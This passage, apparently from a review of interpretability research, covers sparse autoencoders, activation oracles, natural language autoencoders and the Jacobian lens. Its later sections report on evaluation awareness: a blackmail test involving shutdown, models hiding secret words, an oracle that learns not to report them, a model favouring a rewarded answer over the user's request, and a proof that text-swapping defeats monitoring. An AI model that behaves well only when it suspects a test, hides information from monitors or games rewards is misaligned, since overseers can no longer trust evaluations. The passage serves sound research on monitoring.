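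ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b_d$ and $b_e$ are constants. Training adjusts all of these numbers to reduce

$$\text{loss} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(h)$$

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalizes large values, which pushes most of them to zero.

Suppose activations have two numbers and the dictionary has three vectors: (1, 0) for chess, (0.6, 0.8) for French and (−0.6, 0.8) for legal language. The activation (2.6, 0.8) is twice the chess vector plus the French vector, but there are other ways to write it. With $\lambda$ = 0.1, three of the options are:

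| Chess | French | Legal | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 2.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.90 |

The first two reconstruct the activation perfectly, so only the penalty favours "chess and French" over "chess and law". Other designs enforce sparsity differently. TopK autoencoders keep a fixed number of the largest values, and JumpReLU autoencoders keep the values that exceed a learned threshold.

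Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activations. They chose a simple encoder partly because a more powerful method might recover features that the network couldn't access, much as a powerful probe can compute labels that the network doesn't compute itself. They take no position on whether networks are made of features or features are just a convenient description.

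### Labels from examples

A dictionary has too many features for people to label by hand, so researchers usually have a language model label them. In a typical procedure, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the passages that activated a feature most strongly and asked for a short description, such as "math expressions". A separate instance of GPT-4o-mini then received the description and 100 passages, half of which activated the feature, and predicted which ones did. For a standard dictionary on Gemma-2-2B, the predictions were 90% accurate on average.

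A label can score well and still be wrong. Suppose a feature responds to instructions, and most of the instructions in the sample are in recipes. The label "cooking" would score nearly as well as "instructions", because few random passages contain one without the other. To tell which label is right, a researcher would need passages that contain only one, such as software manuals and restaurant reviews.

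The score also depends only on when the feature is active, not on what later layers do with it. Bricken and colleagues therefore want an interpretation to fit the feature's effects as well. These effects provide an independent check because the autoencoder's loss doesn't depend on the network's output.

### Looking for the squares of a board

Board games provide a stricter test, because researchers know many of the variables that a good dictionary should contain. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained more than 500 autoencoders on the Othello network and as many on a similar network trained on chess games. They used two scores:

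- Coverage finds the single feature that best predicts each property, such as "there is a knight on f3", and averages how well these features do.
- Reconstruction uses all the active features together. It first finds the features that are at least 95% reliable as signs of some property, then fills in the board from whichever of them are active.

Both use F1, which combines precision (how often the property holds when the feature is active) with recall (how often the feature is active when the property holds). These are the best results:

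| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Dictionary, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The dictionaries recovered most of the board but seldom had one feature per piece and square. Features for common groups of pieces would explain this. When such a feature is active, every piece in its group is present, but it is inactive in most positions that contain only some of them. As a detector of one of those pieces, a feature with 100% precision and 35% recall has an F1 of only 0.52.

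The Othello coverage score may be too low. According to *From States to Dynamics*, the scoring method divides by 192 properties although only 128 can count toward the score, which caps coverage at 0.667. The probes' score of 0.99 seems inconsistent with that cap, so Karvonen and colleagues may have calculated it differently.

The choice of autoencoder can matter a lot. *From States to Dynamics* compared eight types with similar numbers of active features, and their reconstruction scores ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports little difference between the best scores of several types, and most of those scores came from dictionaries with fewer active features.

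Some features detected something other than the listed squares, such as a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board, or a move that answers a check by creating a pin. But many features only reflected superficial properties, such as the presence of a particular token. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on the researchers' preconceptions, because the scores only count properties that someone listed.

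### Random networks and random dictionaries

Dictionaries did very badly on untrained board-game networks, so their success on trained ones reflects something the networks learned. Label scores for language models are weaker evidence of learning. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They scored each feature's label by having a language model use it to judge whether a passage had the right tokens marked. Scores for trained and random models were similar in many settings, especially for the larger models. They fell to about chance only when the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared.

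A likely reason is that a random network still preserves information about which word it received. The random models' features tended to respond to one or a few tokens, and a feature that responds to a single word is easy to label. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, but the label scores didn't reflect this. Heap and colleagues suggest that board games differ because a useful concept in chess, unlike a word in a text, needn't be rare.

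Korznikov and colleagues randomized the dictionary instead of the network. In one version, each vector had to stay close to its random starting direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). For one type of autoencoder, this version's labels scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for those of a normally trained one. This version also did about as well when the researchers used features to edit facts, such as changing the country Paris is in to Japan without changing the language spoken there.

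Training can still change the vectors a good deal under this restriction. A vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to it, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the researchers held the vectors completely fixed, variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58 and the editing score fell from above 0.7 to about 0.6. But a single feature from the fixed dictionary could still predict concepts such as a text's topic about as well as one from a trained dictionary, since some of the 73,728 features will match a concept by chance.

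### Splitting, absorption and size

The features in a dictionary depend on its size. In a larger dictionary, a feature for chess may split into separate features for openings, endgames and famous players.

Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose the activation for "snake" is the sum of two perpendicular vectors of length 1, one for words that begin with S and one for snakes. Using a separate feature for each vector adds $2\lambda$ to the penalty. A single feature that points halfway between them can reconstruct the same activation with a value of 1.41, which adds only $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favours a "snake" feature that includes the initial S, and a "begins with S" feature that is inactive for "snake".

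*A is for Absorption* (2024) documents this in a published set of dictionaries for Gemma. Features that seemed to detect a word's first letter were inactive for some words starting with that letter, while another feature carried the information and affected the output. None of the dictionaries identified first letters as well as a linear probe, and tuning reduced absorption without eliminating it. A researcher who monitors a model with one feature could therefore miss cases that the feature's label covers.

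*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares dictionaries of different sizes. The larger ones contained some features that the smaller ones lacked and others that resembled features in the smaller ones. The researchers also trained a second autoencoder on a dictionary's vectors, which it split into further interpretable parts. They conclude that larger dictionaries are unlikely to converge on one correct set of units and that the choice of size is subjective.

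### Is any dictionary the right one?

Even when the dictionary's size is fixed, the features it learns depend on the random starting weights. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported this in a 2025 paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that if two runs disagree, they can't both have found the network's true features. Some limits also remain no matter how much training is done. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that reconstruction alone can't separate two features that always occur together.

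Korznikov and colleagues tested how well autoencoders recover a known dictionary of 3,200 vectors from artificial activations. Each activation had 100 dimensions and was a sum of about 20 of the vectors. When some vectors were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder all explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the vectors and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered vectors were among the most common.

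Mathematicians have found conditions under which a dictionary is recoverable. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) cites a proof for sparse autoencoders, but it requires extremely sparse features whose vectors never point in similar directions. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, build a definition on a condition of this kind. They call a dictionary's vectors representational atoms if each activation is a sum of at most $K$ of them and the largest overlap between any two, $\mu$, satisfies

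$$\mu < \frac{1}{2K - 1}$$

In the chess example, $K$ is 2, so the overlap must be below 1/3. The ordinary overlap between the chess and French vectors is 0.6, so the condition fails, and the same activation could be either "chess and French" or "chess and law". Hu and colleagues use a measure of overlap adapted to the dictionary and replace the all-or-nothing condition with a score called stability, which is roughly the share of cases that satisfy the condition.

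One paper proposes an autoencoder with learned thresholds for both positive and negative values. In language models, it explained 95–97% of the variance, with a stability above 98%. Across 40 combinations of data, model and autoencoder, stability correlated at 0.71 with ratings of how consistent the features' meanings were.

Individual atoms rarely matched human concepts, however. Hu and colleagues compared the atoms with the basic units of meaning in HowNet, an expert-annotated dictionary. Only about 1% of these units matched a single atom, and most needed more than six. Hu and colleagues conclude that atoms are finer than human concepts. This may be true, but the search selected whichever atoms improved the match, so combinations were bound to do at least as well as single atoms.

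Stability also doesn't establish that a dictionary is the one the network uses. On Gemma-2 models, JumpReLU dictionaries had a stability of 94–98% and TopK dictionaries only 39–54%. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, where the true vectors were known, TopK recovered far more of them than JumpReLU did. The conditions differed, but treating stable vectors as the true ones would be risky.

### From a list to a structure

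Even the right dictionary would output only a list of active features for a sentence. That list doesn't specify who did what to whom unless the dictionary has features for pairs such as *cats-as-subject*.

Zhang and McCoy show that features for pairs of a word and a role can share a structure. Their sentences about people in various occupations have 77 possible subjects, 77 possible objects and five verbs, which makes 159 pairs. They calculated one feature for each pair from the role-filler formula they had already fitted, instead of training an autoencoder. The encoder works the same way as their constructed probes. All 159 features come from 82 word vectors and three role vectors.

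The constructed dictionaries explained 96% of the variance on average, slightly less than trained ones. They scored between 95% and almost 100% on a test of whether each feature is more active when its pair is present. Ordinary TopK dictionaries scored between 73% and 98%, which is unsurprising because their training did not specify the pairs.

The high variance explained is weaker evidence for role-filler structure than it seems. For the three language models, the formula itself explained only 64–74% of the variance, while the dictionaries built from it explained 98–99%. The formula predicts an activation from the words alone, whereas a dictionary receives the activation and can give each feature any strength, so it can also reproduce variation that the formula doesn't explain.

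The construction also required knowing the roles in advance. An ordinary autoencoder might learn the same 159 features, but a researcher would still have to discover that they form a grid of words and roles. A grid is also not enough for more complicated sentences, as Fodor and Pylyshyn's example with John, Mary, Bill and Sally showed.

### Finding what nobody listed

Several critics don't want to abandon dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, and Heap and colleagues say their own results don't rule out that dictionaries find meaningful features in trained models. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) even favours dictionaries over linear probes for studying how the Othello network combines simple features into complex ones.

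Kenny Peng and colleagues offer a more specific defence of dictionaries in their 2025 paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. When researchers already know which concept to look for, a probe will usually do better, as it did for chess squares and first letters. A dictionary is more useful for suggesting concepts that nobody had thought of. For this purpose it doesn't have to be complete or unique, because researchers can test each suggestion with new inputs and interventions. For example, a feature that detects pins is a real discovery about a chess network even if another dictionary would have split it into two features.

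Dictionaries can also help without labels. *From States to Dynamics* tests whether illegal moves in Othello can be detected from how far the network's activations shift between moves. An illegal move was rated more suspicious than a legal one 68% of the time using the raw activations, and about 75% of the time using the best of eight dictionaries.

This defence seems right, but it applies only to the features a dictionary finds. Finding no feature for deception would be weak evidence that a model never represents deception, because the dictionary might have absorbed it into narrower features or missed it. In the artificial test, the autoencoders missed mainly rare features, and a goal that affects a model's behaviour in only a few situations would probably correspond to a rare feature.

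## Describing activations in natural language

Someone has to label every feature that a sparse autoencoder finds, and a list of active features doesn't show how they relate to each other. Some newer methods turn an activation directly into words, without using a dictionary of features. An English description isn't limited to a fixed list of variables, and it can express relations, such as who helped whom in "the spy helped the poet."

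Researchers use three kinds of tools to describe activations in words. An activation oracle answers questions about an activation. A natural language autoencoder writes a text that a second model can use to rebuild the activation. A lens ranks the words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce.

### Asking questions about an activation

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built their oracles from copies of the language models they wanted to study. An oracle's prompt contains a placeholder token and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Early in the oracle's calculation, a program adds the activation $v$ to the oracle's own vector $r$ at the placeholder, after scaling it to the same length:

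$$r' = r + \lVert r \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The oracle then writes an answer as usual. The researchers trained it on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about an assistant's hidden instructions (for example, to talk like a pirate), answering yes/no questions about a text, and predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the activation. In each case, the researchers knew the right answer from the text.

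Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on content that appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. Earlier researchers had trained models to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle was usually wrong, but it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues warn that an oracle will often give an answer even when it has little evidence for one.

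In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) found that an oracle's stated confidence was not a useful signal of whether its answer was right. They tested four oracles on the secret-word task, where accuracy ranged from 17% to 65%, and asked each to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. For a model whose secret word was "blue", one oracle gave 100% confidence for both a right answer and a wrong one.

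The best method was to compare the probabilities that the oracle assigned to the 20 possible words. This improved accuracy for every oracle and more than doubled it for one. But it requires a list of possible answers, which researchers lack when the task is open-ended.

It is also risky to conclude that content is absent just because an oracle doesn't report it. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on activations from models that were hiding a word. In the clearest case, the oracle named the word only 35% of the time, compared with 94% for an oracle trained on the original model and 71% for oracles trained on models hiding other words. Probes could still recover the word from the oracle's own activations, so the oracle had the information but had learned not to report it.

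### Rebuilding an activation from a text

An oracle can train only on questions whose answers researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train without such answers. Their system has two language models. The verbalizer, AV, turns an activation $h$ into a short text $z$. The reconstructor, AR, receives only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average squared error:

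$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot \mid h)} \Big[ \lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2 \Big]$$

A sparse autoencoder also rebuilds activations, but here a text takes the place of the list of features.

This formula does not require the text to make sense to people. In some early runs, the text turned into gibberish while the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. After this stage, the reconstructions typically explained 0.3–0.4 of the variance.

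The researchers then switched to reinforcement learning, which rewarded the verbalizer for texts that led to accurate reconstructions and penalized it for moving too far from its earlier style. This raised the variance explained to 0.6–0.8.

The researchers tested whether the texts relate to what a model does by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus normally ends the second line with "rabbit". The verbalizer's text for the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that Opus plans the rhyme before it starts the second line.

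They edited this text to replace "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They then rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference between the two to the real activation, at a chosen strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert} \qquad \text{where} \qquad \Delta = \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{edited}}) - \mathrm{AR}(z)$$

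This worked about half the time, producing lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Some of the other results were odd, and replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus. The text apparently captured part of the plan, but the reconstruction may be too inaccurate, or Opus may store some of the plan at other layers or tokens.

The verbalizer's explanations also contain false details. Those for the couplet referred to earlier lines of verse that didn't exist. The explanation for a passage about Korean history cited a source, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage never mentions. The rate of false claims about the input stayed roughly the same throughout training. Claims about a passage's general theme were right more often than claims about specifics, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were right more often than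 those that appeared once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading the explanations for themes and checking any conclusion with another method.

Used this way, the method can reveal content that nobody was looking for. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The verbalizer's texts mentioned Russian long before the model had written any, as if the model represented the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected a fault in the training data, and they found examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers were still in the original language. Researchers probably wouldn't have thought to train a probe for this in advance.

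### Ranking the words an activation favours

The logit lens applies $W_U$, the matrix a language model uses to score possible next tokens, to an activation from an earlier layer, as if the layers in between did nothing. It needs no training and works reasonably well near the end of a model, but less well in earlier layers, where the model may encode the same concept in a different direction.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, introduced the Jacobian lens, which takes the later layers into account. For each layer $\ell$, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines

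$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right] \qquad\qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The derivative measures how a small change to the activation at token $t$ would change the final layer's vector at the same token or a later one, $t'$. The researchers average it over tokens and a thousand prompts to find which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce in general, not just in one context. The function *norm* rescales the vector, and *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the result is the logit lens.

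Suppose vectors have two numbers, and in the final layer the first number is the score for "spider" and the second is the score for "web". Suppose also that the later layers usually swap the two numbers. For the activation (0.2, 0.9), the logit lens ranks "web" first. The Jacobian lens applies the swap, gets (0.9, 0.2) and ranks "spider" first. (This leaves out the rescaling, which wouldn't change the order.)

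One experiment used the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens ranked "spider" highly, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the activation's components along the directions for "spider" and "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated this with 50 questions that need an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer. This suggests that the model uses "spider" to work out "8", and that the swap doesn't work just because the "spider" direction contains some of the direction for "8".

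The lens has a direction only for concepts expressed by a single token in the model's vocabulary, so it has none for "tax evasion". The researchers mention extensions that could cover longer phrases. A ranked list of words also doesn't show how the words relate, and Dawlah and colleagues found that the part of the activation this lens picks out preserves little about who did what to whom.

### Identifying a state without describing it

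A natural language autoencoder can produce whole sentences, but a sentence may help to rebuild an activation without being true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, compare the autoencoder to a witness whose description lets the police pick a suspect out of a line-up but may reveal nothing about what the suspect did.

A text might connect an activation with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and add that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right region of activation space. In that case, deleting the claim about bad news would leave the score unchanged. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would affect the score only by changing the reconstruction, and would improve the score if the reconstruction moved closer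 to the real activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that truth matters to the score. Deleting a single true claim from a text worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But all these claims were about the input, not about what the model was doing with it. Deleting a false claim also did more damage if the claim was related to the passage. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the score rewards closeness to the activation, and truth only indirectly. This seems right, since the name of a Korean chronicle could move the reconstruction toward "Korean history" even if the passage never mentions the chronicle.

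The couplet is better evidence for the autoencoder because the researchers changed the text and observed what the model wrote. Šekrst and Geld accept this evidence but point out that it comes from the intervention, not the reconstruction score. They suggest making such interventions routine. A researcher would edit the claim about what a state does and check whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the claim. If it does, the researcher can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation and see whether the model behaves as the edited claim predicts.

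### Swapping words without changing the score

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a text means what a reader takes it to mean. Suppose a verbalizer writes "The spy helped the poet", one program swaps "spy" and "poet" in everything the verbalizer writes, and another swaps them back before the reconstructor receives the text. People read "The poet helped the spy", but the reconstructor gets the original sentence, so every reconstruction is the same as it would be without the swaps.

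The proof covers any rule $\sigma$ that exchanges texts without ever turning two different texts into the same one. If the verbalizer's output goes through $\sigma$ and the reconstructor's input goes through the reverse rule, the two cancel:

$$(\mathrm{AR} \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ \mathrm{AV}) = \mathrm{AR} \circ \mathrm{AV}$$

A reconstruction score depends only on the right-hand side, so we can't use it to detect $\sigma$. But $\sigma$ does affect what a person learns from the text, because that depends on whether the person and the verbalizer use words the same way.

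The proof doesn't show that real autoencoders use words in strange ways. They start from ordinary English summaries, and the penalty keeps them close to that style. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the texts and translated them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse. This is good evidence that the autoencoders don't swap the meanings of single words. If "spy" meant "poet" but "secret agent" kept its usual meaning, paraphrasing "spy" as "secret agent" would spoil the reconstruction.

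The more realistic danger is that training does not remove false claims written in plain English. Denamganaï cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who started one autoencoder from deliberately implausible explanations. Its reconstructions explained 0.68 of the variance, close to the 0.70 for a standard autoencoder, but a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard one.

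### True accounts and close rivals

Denamganaï also tested how much a reader can learn from the texts, using published autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each of 96 real conversations for Qwen and 93 for Gemma, a language model wrote short, true accounts covering aspects such as the topic or what the user asked for. It then wrote up to eight altered versions of each account by changing one or two claims, such as turning a "reality-shifting" adventure into a "time-travelling" one.

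Another language model acted as the judge. It received the verbalizer's text for one activation near the end of the conversation and had to pick the true account. Because the rivals are edited copies, a judge can sometimes spot the original without any evidence. To measure this, Denamganaï repeated the test with the text from a different conversation and called the result the floor. The gain is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the right text makes up:

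$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

The score is the share of rival accounts that the judge ranks below the true one. For Qwen, the judge scored 0.615 with the right text and 0.563 with the wrong text. The gain of 0.052 is about 12% of the maximum possible gain of 0.437.

The reconstructor can also act as a reader. It turns each account into an activation, and the account whose activation is closest to the one it rebuilds from the verbalizer's text wins. These are the gains for Qwen:

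| Evidence and reader | Original wording | True account paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript, language-model judge | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Verbalizer's text, language-model judge | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Verbalizer's text, reconstructor | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Activation, reconstructor | 17.7% | 2.4% |
| Activation, linear probe | 17.3% | 4.9% |

The reconstructor's gains almost disappeared when Denamganaï paraphrased the true account but not the rivals, so it had mostly been responding to wording. The judge's small gain remained. With Gemma's texts, the judge gained about 25% in both conditions.

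The results were much better when the competing accounts were true accounts of other conversations. Most readers of Qwen's activations and texts then gained between 58% and 74%. The texts were usually good enough to identify the right conversation but seldom to distinguish a true account of it from a similar false one, much as Šekrst and Geld's objection would suggest.

It is less clear that the verbalizer caused the poor result. The probe on the activation also did badly, so a single activation near the end of a conversation may not preserve many of the details. The transcript's near-perfect result is also partly due to how Denamganaï chose the rivals, keeping only those that another judge had rejected after reading the transcript.

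Other methods of reading activations did no better. The judge gained at most 7% with the logit lens. It gained 19% with an activation oracle for Gemma, though the oracle received only the request "Describe this text." and might do better with specific questions.

### A hint that the explanations leave out

A second experiment tested something that readers can't determine from the transcript. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, sometimes after a hint. Without a hint, Qwen answered B to one question. It switched to D when the prompt included a professor's opinion that the answer was D. In a control prompt, the professor favoured B, and Qwen answered B again.

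On both prompts with hints, the model gives the answer the professor suggested, but the hint caused that answer only on the first. The only way to tell is to compare the answers with the one from the run that had no hint.

Linear probes could partly distinguish the two cases from the activation just before the answer. On two sets of questions, they scored 0.73 and 0.72 for Qwen and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma, where guessing would score 0.5. Yet none of the 465 explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint.

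A reader who knows the right answers could do well by guessing that the hint was the cause whenever it pointed to a wrong option. Denamganaï therefore also scored the readers on questions where every hint was wrong. Readers of the explanations gained no more than 8% on any set of questions, and the lens and the oracle did no better.

This is stronger evidence against the verbalizer than the test with rival accounts, because the probes show that the activation contained the information. But the result covers only one task and one position in the text, and explanations of activations at an earlier token might mention the hint. The probes also had an advantage, since Denamganaï trained them on examples labelled for exactly this difference.

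### Does the model believe that it is in a test?

Safety researchers want to know whether models behave well only because they suspect a test. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer named Kyle was going to shut it down and was having an affair. Opus didn't blackmail him. In one transcript, its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the verbalizer's description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

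Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the method can detect a model's unstated belief that someone is evaluating it. Since nobody can observe the belief directly, they looked for indirect evidence. They took explanations at 50 random tokens of each transcript and flagged the transcript if a grader found signs of this awareness in at least one of them. They then made three checks:

- **Tests against real use.** They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. In real coding sessions, they flagged 2 of 50, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.
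- **Steering.** They compared activations for a prompt stating that the model was undergoing testing with those for a matched prompt. Adding the difference to the model's activations raised the number of flagged transcripts in all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the number.
- **Realism.** They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real use. The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same each time, although several of the differences were within the noise.

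These results show that the explanations track some difference between tests and ordinary use, but Šekrst and Geld argue that the results don't establish what that difference is. A state that encodes "this prompt is artificial" or "this text is formatted like a benchmark" would probably pass the same checks, because tests tend to be artificial and to have a standard format.

One of the original prompts is a chemistry question with four lettered options. The rewritten version begins "Hey, I ran an NMR on a compound" and continues in the same casual tone. The rewrite changes the format, the tone and how likely the prompt is to be a test, so a drop in flagged transcripts could result from any of the three changes.

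The result of the steering check is harder to attribute to format, because the researchers calculated the direction from an explicit statement about testing. But the direction could add the topic of testing without the belief that a test is under way. The two flagged coding sessions suggest that the measure responds to the topic.

Some of the content could also come from the verbalizer, which is itself a language model. Given an activation that encodes only the format of a benchmark, it might add the inference that the model is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this, but they expect it to be less of a problem than when researchers ask the model afterwards, because the verbalizer receives one activation and not the whole conversation.

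The Jacobian lens gives some independent evidence. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that, in alignment tests, the lens ranked words such as "fake" and "fictional" highly, and that removing the corresponding directions could make the model behave badly in ways it otherwise hadn't. The state therefore seems to affect what the model does. But "fake" and "fictional" describe an artificial situation at least as well as they describe a test.

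Even if the activation's content were "this is a test", calling it a belief would be a further claim about the model's attitude to that content. The same issue arises in a simpler experiment, where a user asked Opus for a random odd number but a formula in the prompt rewarded even ones. Opus usually gave an even number. The researchers edited the verbalizer's text to say that even numbers were penalized, and added the resulting difference to the activation. Opus then gave odd numbers more often.

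Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the text captures the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit may work like an extra line in the prompt. The state clearly influences the choice, but it could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a disposition to give a certain kind of answer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using their measure of test awareness only to compare evaluations or conditions. They caution that a result of 20% doesn't mean the model thinks there is a 20% chance of a test, and that their rule of flagging a transcript on the basis of any one of 50 tokens is arbitrary. In the blackmail test, the model openly mentioned a test in more transcripts than they flagged.

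To separate the rival contents, a researcher would have to vary them independently, like the colour and ripeness of the apples in Pohl and colleagues' example. The researcher could first give the model a real user's prompt that looks exactly like a benchmark, such as an exam question that a student pasted into a chatbot. The second prompt could be realistic and casually worded, but come with good evidence that it is part of a test. If the explanations mentioned a test for the second prompt but not the first, the state would be unlikely to encode only the format.

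A model that behaves better whenever a prompt looks artificial will give misleading test results, whether or not it believes it is being tested. More realistic prompts might solve the problem if the model responds only to the format, but a model that can work out that it is being tested might do so from other clues.
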